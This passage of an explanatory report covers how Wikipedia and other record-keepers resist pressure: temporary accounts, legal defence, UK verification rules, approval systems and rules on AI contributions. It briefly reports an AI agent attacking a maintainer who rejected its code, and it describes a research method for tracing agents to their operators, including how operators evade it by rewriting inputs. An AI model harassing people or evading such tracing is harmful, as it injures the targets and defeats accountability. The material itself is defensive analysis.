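According to Wikipedia's page on temporary accounts, when someone makes an edit without logging in, the software stores a cookie, a small identifying file, in their browser and creates a temporary account with a name such as ~2025-82295-62. Later edits from the same browser appear under that name, even if the person's IP address changes. The cookie expires after 90 days, and the next edit creates a new account. To slow down vandals, the software allows at most six new temporary accounts a day from one IP address.

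Wikipedia still stores the IP address behind each edit for 90 days. Administrators, CheckUsers and editors who obtain a special right can see it. Wikipedia's temporary account IP viewer page lists the requirements for applicants: a six-month-old account, at least 300 edits and a demonstrated need. About 800 people on English Wikipedia could view addresses in spring 2026, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *We 4.8.3 cont'd Post-TA enwiki Sentiment Survey*.

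Many people can still see the IP address behind a temporary account, which is a risk for an editor whom a government wants to arrest. The Wikimedia Foundation has already banned editors in the Middle East and North Africa for their ties to outside parties, and a government could also threaten or bribe an editor with access. Temporary accounts therefore protect better against a stranger reading the edit history than against a state with a helper inside Wikipedia. They also don't hide addresses that Wikipedia published before it introduced them.

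The Foundation tightened its rules on disclosure in December 2025. Sifaoui (2025) explains in *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* that people with access may use temporary accounts' IP addresses only to deal with abuse, and may not link an account to its address when publicly explaining a block. But a single mistaken disclosure no longer means immediate loss of access, which is fair to volunteers who make an honest mistake, even though one such disclosure could get a Belarusian editor arrested.

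Editors who patrol for vandalism complained that the change slowed their work. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Analyzing the roll-out of temp accounts on major pilots* compared the 30 days before and after the change on 18 sites. It found no significant change in the number of edits, the total number of blocks or the share of logged-out edits that other editors reversed. Blocks on IP addresses fell from 46.3% of all blocks to 20.4%, while over the same period in 2024 they fell from 37.8% to 32.6%. Administrators seem to have blocked temporary accounts instead.

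English Wikipedia showed a similar pattern, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis*. Foundation staff also measured how long sock-puppet investigations took and found nothing "obviously detrimental". However, the Foundation acknowledges in *Pull and normalize data from enwiki SPI* that this measure leaves out cases that are still open. If hidden addresses made some cases very hard to solve, the measure would miss them. In April 2026, 676 editors answered a survey about the change, and the Foundation circulated the results internally.

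These checks suggest that the harm to Wikipedia is small, but they don't measure the benefit, because the statistics don't show when the police failed to find an editor.

### Legal fees and a human rights team

Storing little information about editors also protects them from lawsuits and official demands. In the first half of 2024, the Wikimedia Foundation received 26 formal requests for information about users and supplied it in two cases, according to 404 Media. Some of the other 24 requests may have been too weak to succeed even if the Foundation had stored more.

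The Foundation's legal defence programme pays for lawyers in some cases when someone takes an editor to court over work done in good faith. Like anti-SLAPP laws, this helps against a SLAPP, but it is of limited use in a country where the courts do what the government wants.

Some Wikipedia editions let an editor open a second account for controversial subjects and register it privately with administrators. This separates the risky edits from years of revealing talk-page comments, which should make the editor harder to identify. But the editor has to trust the administrators not to reveal that the two accounts are linked.

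The Foundation also has a human rights team, which has concentrated on countries where free expression is under attack. In early 2025 one of its lawyers suggested the team might need a larger role everywhere. By July 2026 the Foundation was expanding the team in response to growing harassment, surveillance and retaliation, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the Internet*. No public figures exist on how many arrests or threats the team has prevented, and they would be hard to produce.

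The Wikimedia Foundation leaves decisions about content to volunteers, so threatening its chief executive is unlikely to get a sentence changed. A court can still force the Foundation to act, as one did in the ANI case.

### Britain and the verification of users

A law written for other purposes can weaken these protections. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 puts the heaviest duties on "Category 1" services, which the government defined mainly with large social media platforms in mind. These services must offer adult users a way to verify their identity and let them filter out unverified users. The Wikimedia Foundation feared that Wikipedia would have to verify its editors.

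The duty has a reasonable purpose, since much online abuse comes from anonymous accounts and a journalist like Maria Ressa might be glad to filter them out. But Wikipedia editors work on the same text. If a verified user could shut out unverified editors, those editors might be unable to correct what that user wrote. Verification would also create a record of editors' names that a hacker might steal or a court might demand.

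The Foundation and a Wikipedia editor challenged the regulation that defines Category 1. The judge, Johnson (2025), rejected the challenge on 11 August 2025 in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology*, but said the ruling did not give the government and the regulator, Ofcom, "a green light" to impede Wikipedia's work significantly. The Signpost reported that ministers might have to change the regulations or exempt some kinds of service if the duties impeded that work significantly. *Wikipedia loses UK Safety Act challenge* reported that the Foundation could also sue again if the government tried to make it verify users.

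On 10 July 2026 Ofcom told the Foundation that Wikipedia was not a Category 1 service for now. It put the site on a list of "emerging" Category 1 services, which Ofcom says have no extra duties. Ofcom could still reconsider, and MLex's *Wikipedia renews calls for UK online safety rethink despite categorization reprieve* (2026) quotes the Foundation as calling any future designation "an existential threat".

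Britain was not trying to change any article, so the dispute is not a pressure campaign. It still matters to editors in other countries, because Wikipedia's critics in the United States have also called for identity checks. The critics are right that a pseudonym can hide an editor paid by a company or a government.

### Records that no one person can change

Some Wikipedia editions hold back edits by newcomers and people without accounts until a trusted volunteer approves them, and readers see the last approved version until then. Tran and colleagues studied 17 editions in the year before and the year after each one introduced this system. The number of bad edits that readers could see dropped sharply, while the share of newcomers who returned fell by only about 2%.

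The delay is a bigger problem. German Wikipedia had almost 20,000 reviewers when Tran and colleagues wrote, and the median wait for an edit made without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had about 2,400 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. Trusted editors can publish without waiting, so the system does little to stop them from giving in to pressure.

A stricter version would have changed the outcome in Myrnohrad, where a false edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map decided a bet. If the mapping software had required a colleague's approval before any change appeared, the colleague would have found no evidence of a Russian advance, the public map would not have changed, and the "yes" bets would have lost. The institute called the edit "unapproved", which suggests that it already had an approval step but its software let someone skip it.

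A public change log would have helped too, though less. Traders could have seen that the junction turned red overnight without a stated source, but Polymarket might still have paid the winners before anyone investigated.

Requiring two people to approve each change protects existing text better than it protects new reporting. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of giving in to a threat or bribe, independently of the other. If one person controls the record, a false change succeeds 20% of the time. If two must agree, it succeeds 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the time. But someone who wants to keep a true statement out needs only one of them to give in, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 36%.

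A newspaper could let a reporter publish as usual but require two editors to approve any later change to a disputed fact, though this would slow honest corrections a little. Fabian could then have truthfully told the gamblers that he had no power to alter the report. They might not have believed him, and they could have threatened the editors too, but they would have had to frighten more people.

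Group decisions protect record-keepers only if the person applying the pressure can't choose the group's members. The European statistics code avoids this risk by leaving the decision to one statistician. Statistics offices may be better protected by one independent head and a published method that outsiders can check.

Independent records also make false records easier to detect, as provincial price indexes did in Argentina. Comparing independent records can also help prediction markets choose their sources and AI developers check their data. An outside archive's copies of web pages can reveal an unannounced change to a news report, but the archive must be trustworthy too. The Signpost reported in March 2026 that English Wikipedia had decided to stop relying on the archive archive.today after an attack on a blog and the discovery of altered content.

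### Rules on AI contributions

English Wikipedia's editors have rules on AI-generated articles that protect volunteers' time. They allowed administrators to delete unreviewed AI-generated pages quickly and organised a project to clean up the rest, before adopting a guideline against AI-written articles in March 2026.

The problem was growing before the guideline. In October 2025, Bri and colleagues published a graph in which edits by accounts blocked for using language models doubled about every 100 days. At that rate, the number of edits would increase more than twelvefold in a year. But the count includes only blocked accounts, so it would also rise if administrators became better at noticing AI writing.

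Fewer people now enforce Wikipedia's rules. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 25 years of edits to English Wikipedia and found that a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of the work of running the site. They found little evidence that AI had changed this trend by July 2025, so the shortage mostly predates AI.

Korean Wikipedia chose to make AI use visible instead of forbidding it. One of its editors built WikiVault, which translates and drafts articles and tags every edit made with it. Only 55 people used it in its first ten months, yet it accounted for 11.1% of new articles and 27% of added content (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026, *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*). Reviewers could not keep up, and the community later limited its use. The tags help reviewers find honest users' work, but someone running a covert campaign would use a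 different tool.

The open-source project matplotlib requires a person to vouch for new code. This rule kept the agent's submission out, but Scott Shambaugh became a target for applying it. A project could reduce that risk by announcing such decisions in the name of the whole team. There is no evidence yet on whether this would deter an agent, which could still search the project's history for an individual's name.

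### Tracing an agent to its owner

Shambaugh never learned who ran the agent that attacked him. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the account behind such an agent. Most capable agents use a model on an AI company's servers, and the method relies on the company's logs of the model's input.

An authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, first puts a distinctive signal where the agent will read it. In Shambaugh's case, this could have been an invented reference number in a reply to the rejected code. The investigator notes when the agent reads the reply and asks AI companies to search their logs from around that time for the number. A company that finds the number can warn or suspend the account, or give the details to investigators through a legal process.

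A reference number is easy to find if the operator isn't trying to hide. In tests, the researchers recovered every one they had placed in a conversation. But an operator can use a second program to rewrite everything before the model sees it, which may remove the number. For such cases the researchers combine less obvious signals, such as the writer's tone and habits, and the AI company's software looks for sessions that contain enough of them.

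With five signals planted and three needed for a match, this method found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. Ordinary rephrasing reduced the success rate to 83.1%. When the operator knew the full list of possible signals and rewrote any that appeared, the rate fell to 19.2%. Planting nine signals made the method more robust, and removing them also removed 28% of the names in the messages.

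Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. If 10,000 unrelated conversations took place in the search period, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the right one. The strictest conversation setting that Chocron and colleagues highlight would produce about 20, but miss 21% of the marked conversations. The researchers treat the matches as leads for someone to review, which is sensible because an account may also be under a false name.

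The tests used invented conversations, stored web pages and a purpose-built hacking agent, so the method still needs a trial on a real harassment case. It cannot trace agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. The Chinese operators who harassed dissidents ran some of their own models, and open-weight models keep improving. The method would work best against operators who are careless or want the strongest commercial models.

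A government could also use it to unmask people, by planting a phrase on a Wikipedia talk page and asking an AI company which customer's assistant had read it. The proposal limits searches to authorised requests with a legitimate basis, but the authorities it is meant for include police forces, and police in Belarus arrest editors. AI companies would need to refuse such requests, as the Wikimedia Foundation often does.

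### Which defences address which levers

The table includes tampering and automated pressure alongside the five levers, because some of the same defences apply.

| Lever or method | Main defences | Evidence of effect | Main gap or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and abuse | Group decisions; human rights team | Editors reversed Mathis's forced deletion; no figures for the team | Threats can still make people stop writing |
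| Unmasking | Little stored data; temporary accounts; separate accounts for risky subjects | Two disclosures from 26 requests in early 2024; no count of editors kept safe | Dishonest editors can hide too; insiders can see addresses |
| Lawsuits and prosecution | Legal fees programme; anti-SLAPP laws | No figures for the programme; too early to judge the European directive | Little help where courts serve the government |
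| Dismissal or loss of funds | Legal independence for statisticians; outside checks on figures | Greece's deficit figure survived | Georgiou still faced years of prosecution |
| Bribery | Sourcing rules; approval by two people | No direct test against bribes | Slower corrections; one bribed reviewer can block a true addition |
| Tampering | Page locks; approval before publication; independent records | Approval hid most bad edits on 17 Wikipedias | Delays; locks and account rules deter useful contributors |
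| Sock puppets and AI agents | Investigations; AI rules; tracing through AI companies | Editors caught two suspected agents in March 2026; tracing worked in laboratory tests | Well-disguised accounts and privately run models |
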